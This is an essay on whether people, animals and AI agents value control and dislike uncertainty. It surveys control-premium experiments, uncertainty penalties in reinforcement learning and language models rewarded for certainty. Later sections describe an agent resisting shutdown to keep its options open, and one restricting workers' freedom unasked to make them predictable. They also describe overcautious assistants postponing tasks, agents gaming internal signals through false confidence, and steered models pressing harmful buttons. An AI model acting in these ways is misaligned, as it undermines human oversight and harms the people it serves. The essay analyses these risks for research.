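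Reduced pain could also help explain why animals fail to escape, since weaker pain gives them less reason to try, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Helpless dogs still whimpered and jerked during the shocks, and they failed to escape even when Overmier and Seligman increased the current from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamps. In another yoked experiment, mice that had received inescapable shocks were the slowest to swim out of a flooded alley, where they received no shocks.

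## Paying to decide for oneself

Economists have tried to measure how much people value control, which pain ratings and escape tests do not show. They offer people more money for letting someone else, or a computer, determine what they earn. Their measure, the control premium, is the expected earnings that people give up to stay in control.

### Betting on one's own answer

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what participants believed about their chances, betting on themselves would have maximised their expected earnings 56.4% of the time. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

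Owens and colleagues (2012) describe the procedure in an earlier version of the paper. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, first looked at each question briefly and estimated how likely they or their partner were to answer it correctly. They then chose between pairs of bets that each paid $20 for a correct answer. Someone who had estimated 50% for her own question and 60% for her partner's would give up 0.1 × $20 = $2 in expected winnings by betting on herself. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because her estimate already includes any overconfidence.

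The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet. The lower figure counts only people who clearly gave up expected money. By that measure, 18 of 69 people paid to bet on themselves, 6 paid to bet on their partner and 45 did neither, so the average premium came from a minority of participants.

The 2012 version also reports a smaller gap among the 86 people who saw their own estimates while choosing. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, when 56.3% would have maximised their earnings. Another 22 people, who saw the questions instead and never gave estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The published gap may therefore come from comparing some people's choices with other people's beliefs, which is weaker evidence than comparing each person's choices with their own.

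People usually know less about a partner's ability than about their own, so they might bet on themselves because they dislike ambiguity. To test this, the researchers gave some participants the partner's own estimate, the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the question's past success rate. The overall gap almost disappeared in this group because a few people who often bet on their partner offset the others, but the typical person's premium did not shrink. The group of 26 people was too small to settle how much ambiguity matters.

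Participants also made a choice whichever bet they took, so they were paying to have their earnings depend on their own performance, not for the right to decide. Perhaps they enjoy testing themselves.

### Pricing a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured the value of that right more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In their experiment, a "principal" could make a decision that affected their own earnings and those of an "agent", or leave it to the agent. Whoever made the decision also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely.

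In the first step, the principal set the minimum effort the agent had to offer to get the right to decide. If the agent offered less, the principal kept that right. The agent did not see the minimum before making an offer, so the principal could not raise it to make the agent work harder. Distrust of the agent's effort should not matter either, because the agent got the right to decide only by committing to at least the minimum.

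In the second step, the researchers turned both arrangements into ordinary lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities but no decision to make. They then found the guaranteed amount each principal considered as good as each lottery.

Suppose a principal has a 60% chance of $20 if she keeps the decision, and will hand the decision over only if the agent's effort gives at least a 70% chance of the same $20. Offered the same chances as plain lotteries, she values them at $11 and $13. Her 70% minimum in the first step means she treated the two arrangements as equally good, although the second lottery is worth $2 more to her, so the right to decide must be worth $2 to her. Both values come from her own choices between lotteries and sure amounts, so they already allow for any dislike of risk.

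Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit. But the method depends on people setting the minimum carefully. Someone who sets a high minimum because the procedure confuses her would also seem to value control.

In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann also used a two-stage experiment and found that the value people placed on deciding for themselves varied with the size of the stakes, the risk and whether they could gain or lose money.

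### Refusing a better adviser

People keep control even when they are only guessing. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analysed the choices of 50 people who tried to pick the better of two shapes. A correct pick won £10 in one part of the experiment and avoided a £10 loss in the other. No rule determined which shape was better, so participants were right half the time. After practising, they could leave each choice to a computer adviser whose success rate and fee they knew.

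Half of the advisers were worth using, but participants used far fewer:

| | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choices left to the adviser | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Control premium per choice | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Premium after allowing for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

The first premium means the average participant was equally likely to guess or use the adviser when guessing was worth £5 and the adviser £8.15. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, so overconfidence explains only part of the difference. Even by their own estimates of their accuracy, they guessed on more than 40% of the occasions when the adviser was better, and used the adviser on fewer than 9% of the occasions when the adviser was worse.

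Distrust is harder to rule out, because participants may not believe that an adviser could be right 80% or 90% of the time in a game with no visible pattern. But if distrust were the only reason for refusing a free adviser worth £8.15, which has a stated success rate of 81.5%, participants would have to believe that its real rate was about 57%, barely better than chance.

Participants also gave up less money for control than the premiums suggest. The researchers paid each person the average result of ten choices drawn at random from 120, so giving up £3.15 on one choice lowered expected pay by less than 3 pence. Over the whole experiment, participants gave up about 70 pence. With so little money at stake, some may have kept choosing just because it was less boring than watching a computer choose.

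The premium for losses is especially uncertain. The points at which people were indifferent between guessing and using the adviser had a standard deviation of £7.23. That is too large for points that all lie within the range of offers, from −£10 to £0, so the statistical model must have placed some outside it, probably for people who hardly ever used an adviser.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew they were losing money, because their average estimate of how well they delegated was close to the truth. But a participant could know that she made many mistakes without knowing that most of them came from keeping control.

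### A choice between equal outcomes

Other experiments offer people and animals a choice that brings no extra reward. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (Leotti and Delgado, 2011), people preferred symbols that meant they would get to choose over symbols that meant they would not. Expecting a choice also increased activity in brain circuits that process reward.

Animals show a similar preference. Around 1980, Charles Catania found that pigeons preferred having several keys that could produce food to having only one, even when they got the same amount of food. Later researchers found the same preference in rats and monkeys. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, animals and people prefer to have a choice even when choosing takes more effort and does not lead to a better outcome.

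This may be partly because it is useful to keep options open. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, give the example of an airline that offers both chicken and pasta. Most people would prefer it to an airline that offers only one, since they may not know until dinner which they will want. Catania suggested that animals evolved to prefer having several sources of food because one may run out or a competitor may take it. A pigeon could have inherited this preference and show it even in an experiment where the second key is useless.

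Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues tested several such explanations in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023). In their first experiment, 58 people repeatedly decided whether to pick one of two images themselves or press a third that the computer had selected. The computer's image paid out as often as the better of the other two, and participants had practised with all three. They chose to pick for themselves 64% of the time.

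In the most useful case, the computer's image always paid out. Of the two images participants could pick from themselves, one always paid out and the other never did. Participants still chose to pick for themselves 66% of the time, although they occasionally picked the wrong image and so earned slightly less. They knew which image paid out, so they gained nothing by exploring or by keeping a second option open. Their preference also stayed steady, whereas it should have faded if it came from curiosity.

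In a second experiment with 36 people, Munuera and colleagues kept the better free image at a 75% chance of a reward and raised the chance for the computer's image:

| Chance of reward from the computer's image | Decisions to pick for oneself |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

People were indifferent on average when the computer's image paid out about 88% of the time, or 17% more often than the better free image. In a third experiment, the researchers weakened the link between what people picked and what they got, and people became less likely to ask for a choice after a round without one. The preference therefore seems to depend partly on whether choosing gives people control, and not only on the act of choosing.

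### Learning more from one's own successes

People may also prefer to choose because they overrate what they have chosen before. Brown University (2014) describes a game in which people picked some characters and received others from the computer. They later preferred the rewarding characters they had picked to equally rewarding ones they had received. Niv and colleagues say this happens because people learn more from rewards that follow a free choice.

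Suppose a person's estimate V of an item's value moves a fraction a of the way towards 1 after each win and a fraction b of the way towards 0 after each loss. If the item wins with probability p, the estimate settles at about

V = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For an item that wins half the time, V is 0.5 if a and b are equal. If wins count twice as much as losses after a free choice, so that a = 2b, V rises to 0.67. The person would then prefer items she had chosen because she overestimated how often they won, without valuing choice itself.

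This bias disappears when p is 1, because V is then 1 whatever a and b are, so it has trouble explaining why people still preferred to choose when the reward was certain. In the second experiment by Munuera and colleagues, people also estimated the odds about equally well for free and forced images. They might still have enjoyed a reward more when they had chosen it, which would be a real benefit of control rather than a mistake about the odds.

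### When people avoid choosing

In 2017, Agranov and Ortoleva reported that some participants paid a small amount to have a coin choose between two lotteries for them. The coin could only pick a lottery they could have picked themselves, so they gave up both money and control. They may have been unable to decide or wanted to avoid blaming themselves for a bad result.

A preference for choice can also weaken when the worst outcome becomes more likely. Munuera and colleagues estimate that 28% of their participants attended to the worst possible result of a free choice and sought choice less as the risk of that result increased. These people feared choosing badly rather than disliked control, but an average preference can still hide opposite motives.

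The evidence on losses conflicts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a control premium for losses as well as gains. But in Leotti and Delgado's *The value of exercising control over monetary gains and losses* (2014), people preferred symbols for an upcoming choice to symbols for no choice when they could gain money, and liked both equally when they could lose it. Similarly, in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses. If lack of control is unpleasant in itself, we would expect people to mind it at least as much when they face a loss as when they face a gain.

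Culture may matter too. Much of this research comes from the United States and Europe, although *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* includes evidence from Japan.

### Liking control or disliking its absence

Even a perfectly measured control premium would not show that lack of control is unpleasant, because someone who gives up $2 to make a decision herself may enjoy deciding, dislike not deciding, or both. People in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues, for example, may have enjoyed picking an image or resented having to press where the computer indicated.

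Comparing another person's decision with chance can separate some of these motives. Suppose the same gamble is worth $12 to someone if she makes the decision, $11 if it is settled by rolling a die and $9 if a stranger decides. She then values deciding for herself at $1 more than leaving it to chance, and would pay another $2 to avoid having the stranger decide.

Some evidence supports this dislike of interference. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their earnings. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a study by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, who attributed people's reluctance to delegate mainly to a dislike of being overruled. Meemann found that people who placed a higher value on decision rights tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, when they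 faced losses, for non-interference.

Participants also kept control when the alternative was a computer, so interference by other people cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people would use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did only if they could slightly adjust its result. Since a little influence was enough, they may have disliked having none more than they enjoyed having a lot. But they may also have wanted to be able to correct an obvious mistake.

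The die is not a neutral baseline either, because the person has no control over it. The missing $1 could reflect lost pleasure or added displeasure. To tell which, researchers would need to ask people how they felt before and after learning whether they would have a choice. If getting a choice improved their mood but not getting one left it unchanged, they would like control without disliking its absence. But mentioning a choice could lead people to expect one, and they might then be disappointed not to get it.

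## Artificial agents rewarded for predictable surroundings

Engineers train many artificial agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as delivering a parcel, but a designer can add an internal reward, which the agent computes from its own state or predictions. A designer who uses this to penalize uncertainty gives the agent an intrinsic aversion of exactly known size, which no experimenter can do with people or rats.

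### Hyvärinen's argument

Hyvärinen proposes such a penalty in *Painful intelligence*, whose second edition appeared in 2024. His argument, in *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration*, has four steps:

1. An agent that is uncertain about the state of the world has more trouble reaching its goals, so uncertainty lowers its future reward. Unpredictability and lack of control do the same.
2. It therefore makes sense for a designer to add an internal penalty for being in such states.
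3. People may have a similar internal system.
4. When control, say, falls below the level the agent expects, the system produces an error signal, which he calls frustration. He holds that frustration is the main cause of suffering, so uncertainty and lack of control would hurt in themselves.

The error signal is useful, in his view, because it teaches the agent not to get into such situations.

The first step is generally true, but uncertainty lowers an agent's reward only if knowing more would change what it does. A delivery robot that cannot predict the shapes of clouds loses no reward. An unpredictable place may also offer more reward than a predictable one, as a busy market does for a trader. A penalty for all uncertainty therefore only roughly approximates the harm that uncertainty does.

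### Counting the same cost twice

The second step has a bigger problem, because an agent that has learned accurate values already accounts for the reward it expects to lose through uncertainty. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel on time and 6 for delivering it late. One of two routes is blocked, the robot does not know which, and a wrong guess makes it late. Its expected reward is 8, but would be 10 if it knew the right route. A robot with accurate values will therefore give up as much as 2 units of reward for a map that shows the right route.

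If the robot also receives an internal penalty of 3 for setting out without knowing the way, it values guessing at 5 and will pay up to 5 for the map. If the map costs 4, the robot buys it and ends up with 6, although it would have earned 8 on average by guessing. The penalty makes the robot worse at its task because the average of 8 already includes the losses from wrong guesses, and the penalty counts them again.

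In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards avoid this problem. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer can safely add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as how near it is to the goal. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. These additions work like changes in height on a walk, where every climb is offset by a descent. Over an endless run they add up to −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same.

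The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward depends on the states and actions but does not have this form, there is some environment and task in which no policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it.

A fixed penalty for every moment of uncertainty does not have this form. If the penalty is b per bit, an agent that spends ten moments with 2 bits of uncertainty loses 20b. A designer who wanted a safe version could treat the agent's beliefs as part of its state and set Φ to −b times their entropy. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then lose 2b when it became uncertain and regain 2b when it became certain again, however long that took.

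But once fully trained, an agent with the safe version would seek certainty only as far as it helps with its task, so it would have no intrinsic aversion to uncertainty. A designer who wants a lasting aversion has to accept that the agent will do worse in some environments.

### Where a separate warning helps

Real agents often lack accurate values for the states they can be in. In *Suffering due to self-needs*, another chapter of his book, Hyvärinen explains that an agent may have too little experience to learn these values, or they may be too complicated to compute. Designers therefore add internal rewards, which can guide the agent in the meantime.

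An internal penalty for uncertainty can protect an agent from rare disasters. Suppose a job earns 3 per step but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of a disaster that loses 50,000. Disasters reduce earnings by an average of 5 per step, so the job loses 2 per step overall. Yet after 1,000 steps, there is about a 90% chance that the agent has never had a disaster, in which case it will estimate that the job earns 3 per step. If the agent is very uncertain while doing this job, a penalty of more than 3 per step would make it stop in time. The same penalty would also make it stop doing a safe job that seemed equally uncertain.

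Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, tested a related kind of warning signal in simulations. Nociception is the body's detection of damage. One simulated agent is a floor layer whose knees wear out at an unknown rate. It cannot safely find out how tough its knees are, because every test wears them further. Some agents receive a signal that grows with the load on the knee and with existing wear. They remember how strong the signal was during each activity and switch to gentler work when it gets too high.

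| Agent | Age when working life ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Feels the signal, remembers it and switches work | 59.6 | 36.1 |

Of 2,000 simulated bodies, 69.3% gained working years from the signal and memory, and none lost any. An agent that forgot the signal each day gained only about one extra year instead of 4.4, because it went back to the harmful work as soon as the signal faded.

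The signal helped much less when the agent had already learned to pace itself by training over many simulated lives. It then gained only 0.65 years and lost some output. Maass concludes that the signal is worthwhile only when an individual cannot predict the threat, can avoid it without giving up much and would lose a great deal by ignoring it. With the signal, a simulated care robot worked for 323 months instead of 51, while a rover did little better than an agent that was simply cautious.

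His signal tracks wear, not uncertainty, and it limits what the agent may do, so these results do not test Hyvärinen's penalty directly. They do suggest that the second step of his argument is more convincing for animals than for most artificial agents. An animal cannot learn from a fatal mistake, but engineers can let a simulated agent die many times before they use it.

### A penalty measured in bits

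A simple formula shows what a lasting penalty does to an agent's choices:

score = expected reward − b × entropy in bits

The weight b sets how many units of reward the agent will give up to avoid one bit of uncertainty. In Hyvärinen's chocolate example, 4 sure pieces score 4, and an even chance of 10 or none scores 5 − b because its entropy is 1 bit. The agent therefore prefers the sure pieces when b exceeds 1.

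Suppose the same agent can choose between an empty room and useful work. Nothing happens in the room, so its reward and entropy are both 0. The work has an average reward of 3 and four equally likely results, so its entropy is 2 bits. The room scores 0 and the work scores 3 − 2b, so the agent prefers the room when b exceeds 1.5.

| b | 4 pieces for sure | 10 pieces or none | Empty room | Useful work |
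|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

With b between 1 and 1.5, the agent turns down the gamble, as many people would, but still goes to work. This range depends on the example. If the work had eight equally likely results instead of four, its entropy would be 3 bits, and the agent would stay in the room whenever b exceeded 1. A designer could cause this accidentally by recording the results of the same work in finer categories.

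The penalty in the formula also doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. With b at 1.25, an even chance of 5 or 6 pieces scores 5.5 − 1.25 = 4.25, so the agent would rather have 4.5 pieces for sure, even though the gamble always pays at least 5. This resembles the uncertainty effect in people's bids for lotteries. Explaining the lottery more clearly can shrink or remove that effect in people, but the agent would show it whenever two equally likely prizes were less than 2.5 pieces apart. If people have a penalty of this kind, it must be much smaller or work differently.

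### Predictability is not control

*Threat as anticipation of possible frustration* groups uncertainty, unpredictability and lack of control as things an internal system could penalise in the same way. But an agent can reduce its uncertainty by going somewhere it has no control.

Empowerment is a measure of control that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next:

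empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H(S′) is the entropy of the next state before the agent's action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. Suppose an agent stands before four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different room. If it picks a door at random, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where it will end up and none after seeing which door it picks, so its empowerment is 2 bits.

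| Situation | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room where nothing changes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four doors, each leading to a random room | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Four doors, each leading to its own room | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Empowerment is zero exactly when every action gives the same probabilities for what follows. Baratta and colleagues use the same criterion for lack of control in rats. The empty room therefore has the best possible score for predictability and the worst possible score for control. A designer who wanted an agent to dislike both uncertainty and lack of control would have to include a separate reward term for each and decide how to weight them.

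An empowerment reward can also be dangerous, because an agent that gets more reward for keeping its options open has a reason to stop people from doing anything that would reduce those options, such as switching it off.

### Agents that minimise surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents whose only reward was for finding themselves in familiar states. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Throughout each episode, or round of play, the agent keeps a running estimate p of how often it meets each state, and its reward for reaching a state s is

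r = log p(s)

Suppose an agent has so far spent 90% of an episode in one state and 10% in another. Its reward, measured in bits, is −0.15 for the common state and −3.32 for the rare one. If it keeps dividing its time this way, its average reward is −0.47, which is the negative of the entropy of the states it visits.

The agents received no reward for playing well but learned to play Tetris, survive attacks in the shooting game Doom, and keep a simulated human figure from falling off a cliff. In another game, enemies chased the agent through a house, and it could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed each time. It therefore had to accept more surprise early to get less later. When the researchers added the surprise penalty to an ordinary task reward, agents learned faster than with the task reward alone.

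These successes depend on the choice of games. Berseth and colleagues deliberately picked unstable worlds, in which disorder increases if the agent does nothing. Tetris blocks pile up and enemies keep firing, so an agent can keep its surroundings predictable only by playing fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that in a static world the agent may easily avoid surprise without learning anything useful. They tell the two kinds of world apart by comparing the surprise-avoiding agent with one that acts at random. In a stable world, the random agent meets hardly any more disorder than the surprise-avoiding one.

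The reward also favours familiar states, whether or not they are good. An agent that has spent most of an episode stuck in a corner gets a high reward for staying there.

Later researchers have mostly used the penalty to supplement another reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated agent that uses prices to influence when people consume electricity. The designers added the surprise penalty to the agent's energy reward with a weight of about 0.12, which they found by trying different values. Energy use was steadier than with the energy reward alone. Steadiness is part of the goal for a power grid, so this result does not show that the penalty would help with a task in which steadiness has no value.

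In 2024 Adriana Hugessen, Glen Berseth and colleagues built an agent that can switch between avoiding surprise and seeking it. It tries both and learns to favour whichever gives it more influence over how disordered its surroundings are, so it usually creates order in chaotic worlds and explores in quiet ones. The agent learned useful behaviour in both kinds of world, whereas agents with only one of the two aims tended to do well in only one. This suggests that adapting to unpredictability is more useful than always avoiding it.

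Other researchers want the agent itself to be easy to predict. In 2023, Daniel Jarne Ornia and colleagues described a method that reduces an agent's reward when its sequence of states is hard to predict. In simulated tasks based on robots working near people, their agents became more predictable while still performing nearly as well as possible. The penalty helps people anticipate what the robot will do, but the robot can still be quite uncertain about them.

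### Curiosity and the dark room

Designers more often reward agents for seeking the unfamiliar. *Suffering due to self-needs* compares two ways of looking for a shop that sells a new gadget. An agent that explores at random keeps returning to the same few shops, many of them the wrong kind. A curious agent gets an internal reward for new information, so it tries each shop once and then moves to another street.

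The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's prediction error. It has a well-known flaw, which is that an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. One solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

If the agent's prediction error on static is 1 bit both before and after learning, its reward is 0. The reward is also 0 in an empty room, because there was no error to begin with. If the error on a puzzle falls from 1 bit to 0.4 bits, the reward is 0.6. An agent with this reward seeks surprises it can learn from, and stops seeking them once it has learned from them.

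The opposite problem, an agent that hides from all surprise, comes up in a debate about the brain. Active inference is a theory in which living things act to minimise surprise. Critics object that an animal could then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing would ever surprise it, but real animals don't do this.

Karl Friston, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied in 2012 that a dark room would surprise an animal that expects to eat, move and explore. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics behind this kind of reply. The surprise of an outcome o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the outcome's probability in the agent's own model of the world. Preferred outcomes have a high probability in this model by design, so the agent is surprised when it does not get them.

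Suppose the model gives being fed a probability of 95% and going hungry 5%. A day with food then brings a surprise of 0.07 bits and a hungry day 4.32 bits. In the dark room the animal is hungry every day, so its average surprise is 4.32 bits. In a town where it finds food on 80% of days, the average is

0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 4.32 ≈ 0.92 bits

The animal goes to the town, as we would expect, even though the town is less predictable than the room. Whether there will be food has an entropy of 0.72 bits in the town and 0 in the room. The reply works because "surprise" here measures how far outcomes fall short of the animal's preferences. The reply therefore defends active inference without supporting the claim that animals dislike uncertainty itself.

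The theory does directly penalise one kind of uncertainty. When the agent compares possible courses of action, it marks down those that lead to states where its observations would be noisy, and gives credit for what it would learn. The balance between these terms and the agent's preferences determines whether it explores or hides. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point to this work as a way to formalise curiosity, which they regard as an adaptation to a world where new things can always happen.

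### Pressure on people to become predictable

People are among the least predictable things in most agents' surroundings, so an agent penalized for uncertainty has a reason to change how people behave. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) discusses this problem using the example of an agent that runs a car factory. The agent's reward is the number of cars it expects to make, minus a penalty if the standard deviation of its output is too high. The penalty gives the agent a reason to gather information and discourages risky investments that raise average output but make actual output very unpredictable.

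But rewarding an agent for predictable surroundings also gives it a reason to make people more predictable. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points for each car of standard deviation in a factory's output. If workers choose their own shifts, the factory makes 100 cars on average, with a standard deviation of 20. With fixed shifts, it makes 99 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

Free shifts: 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 98

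Fixed shifts: 99 − 0.1 × 5 = 98.5

The agent chooses fixed shifts and gives up a car to do so, though nobody asked it to restrict the workers.

Holtman thinks some of this pressure is acceptable. Road signs and lane markings, for example, make drivers more predictable, and most people are glad of them. He worries that an agent might unexpectedly push so hard that people lose their freedom or dignity. His proposed agent has an input terminal through which people can change its reward, and a balancing term that removes its incentive to influence how they use it. People could therefore use the terminal to weaken the penalty.

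This safeguard works only if people notice the pressure, and some kinds are hard to notice. For example, an agent could make its users more predictable just by showing them the options they usually choose. Hyvärinen's penalty would also create more pressure than Holtman's, because it covers uncertainty about the world in general, not just the output of one factory.

### Overcaution and false certainty

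An agent can also reduce its penalty without making the world any more predictable. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews proposals for machines that monitor and regulate their own internal condition, much as the body regulates its temperature. In his formula, the agent's reward is

r = task reward − λ × internal cost

where the internal cost rises when variables such as energy, temperature or uncertainty leave their preferred range, and λ sets how much this matters. He warns that an agent with a strong aversion to uncertainty may refuse to act, keep putting off decisions or withdraw from harmless interactions.

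One of his examples is an assistant that guides people with dementia through daily tasks. If it predicts that a person will become confused, it slows down, simplifies its instructions or postpones the task. That is considerate if the prediction is right. But people with dementia are often hard to read, and an assistant with too high a λ might postpone so many tasks that it no longer helps.

He also warns that the agent may learn to improve the internal signal at the expense of its task. If the signal measures uncertainty, the easiest way to improve it is to become overconfident. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that wrongly assigns one of them a 99% chance computes an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it avoids most of the penalty even though its beliefs have become less accurate. The same danger arises when developers reward a language model for certainty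 about its own answers.

Candia-Rivera recommends separating the part of the system that monitors internal variables from the part that chooses actions, limiting the strength of the internal drives, and checking regularly for this kind of gaming. The surprise-minimising agents already have some of this separation. A separate rule fits their estimate of p to the states they have visited, so they cannot make a state familiar by altering the estimate directly, but they can still choose actions that leave them observing very little.

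He suggests that subtracting the internal cost may prevent an agent from pursuing its task when its internal condition is dangerously unstable, but a large enough task reward would still outweigh that cost. If λ is 2 and the internal cost is 10, any task reward above 20 is enough. An absolute limit needs a separate rule, such as the one he proposes later in the paper, which gives stability priority over exploration. He notes that nobody has yet fully tested the proposed framework.

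### Whether the penalty would be suffering

Hyvärinen imagines a very intelligent thermostat that learns from the weather forecast that the coming night will be too cold for its heating system. In *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration*, he writes that the thermostat suffers from this threat "at least in the computational sense". He means that it performs the computations he believes produce suffering in people, in this case predicting a large loss.

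Even in this computational sense, an internal penalty is not necessarily suffering. In his theory, frustration is the gap between the reward an agent expects and the reward it gets. An agent that expects a penalty of 2 for uncertainty and receives a penalty of 2 is not frustrated. If it had expected only 0.5, the gap would be 1.5. An agent that has always lived in an unpredictable world might therefore receive the penalty constantly without suffering, unless the designer fixed its expectations in advance.

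The minus sign in the reward is weak evidence that the agent dislikes uncertainty. If a task never ends, adding 5 to every reward turns a penalty of 2 into a reward of 3 but leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. As with people who pay for early news or for control, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent dislikes uncertainty or likes certainty.

The more basic doubt is whether such an agent feels anything. In *Epilogue*, the last chapter of the book, Hyvärinen accepts that very simple AI systems compute errors but are hardly conscious, and that we would not say an ordinary thermostat suffers. He also imagines a drug that leaves people's error signals intact but keeps them out of consciousness. If such a drug is possible, the error signal and the felt suffering are separate. He replies that his purpose does not require machines to be conscious, because a model of suffering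 can help people reduce their own suffering even if the model feels nothing.

That is a reasonable defence of the book's practical aim, but it weakens the last step of his argument about uncertainty. If an error signal can work without anyone feeling it, the fact that a signal for uncertainty is useful does not show that uncertainty hurts. Maass's agents, for example, detect damage, remember what caused it and protect their bodies, but he states that he has implemented no feelings or emotions in them.

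Researchers have recently looked for something closer to pain in language models. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found in each of 25 models a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other negative things. The pattern responded when users directed harm at the model, but not when the model observed a user's suffering. Models produced expressions of worthlessness and failure when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern.

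They then let models press buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting a user's photos. Some models with the strengthened pattern chose the harmful button in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally, even when they gained nothing by pressing it. One would expect an animal in pain to choose what relieves it. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern seems to disrupt the models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape the state. They leave open whether the models can suffer, and think suffering plausibly requires consciousness.

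This research has only a limited bearing on a penalty for uncertainty. The models had learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, and had not been penalized for being uncertain. The researchers also define pain as something happening now and to oneself, and distinguish it from fear of what might happen. By that definition, an aversion to uncertainty would be closer to fear.

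Many agents also stop receiving rewards when their training ends. They then follow the policy they have learned, and the program no longer needs to compute the penalty. If such an agent suffered from uncertainty after training, the suffering would have to come from something it had learned, so researchers would have to look for it in the agent's internal activity instead of the reward formula.

Hyvärinen doubts that an internal penalty fully explains why threats are unpleasant for people. His theory traces the suffering to frustration, but a threat feels more like fear, anxiety or stress. He therefore defines threat separately, as the prediction of a sufficiently likely and large loss. On that definition, people fear the loss they might suffer, and uncertainty matters because it leaves the loss possible.

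## Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Researchers have also given language models an internal reward for certainty, which has produced surprising gains but also the false certainty that Candia-Rivera warns about. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The reward is high when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens, or when it reaches the same final answer each time it attempts a question.

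This training is attractive because it needs only questions, without an answer key. Developers usually train a model on maths problems by letting it attempt each one several times and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. Answer keys cost money, and nobody can write one for a question that no expert can answer.

### Three measures of certainty

The simplest reward is negative entropy. If an answer has n tokens, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities just before it writes token i, then

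reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a related measure called self-certainty. For each token, it is

self-certainty = −(1/V) × [log₂(V × p₁) + … + log₂(V × p_V)]

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p₁ to p_V are their probabilities. The reward is the average over the whole answer. The table compares the two measures for a vocabulary of only two tokens.

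| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 2.33 bits |

Raising a token's probability from 90% to 99% lowers the entropy by 0.39 bits but raises the self-certainty by 1.59 bits, because self-certainty depends heavily on how unlikely the other tokens are.

A third reward measures agreement among several attempts at the same question:

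reward = attempts with this final answer / all attempts

If five of eight attempts end in the answer 12, each of those five gets a reward of 5/8. Some versions give 1 to attempts with the most common answer and 0 to all others. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording.

In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the model writes seven answers to each problem, and training depends on how they compare:

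advantage = (the answer's reward − average reward of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all seven answers are wrong, the most confident of them still becomes more likely.

### Gains without an answer key

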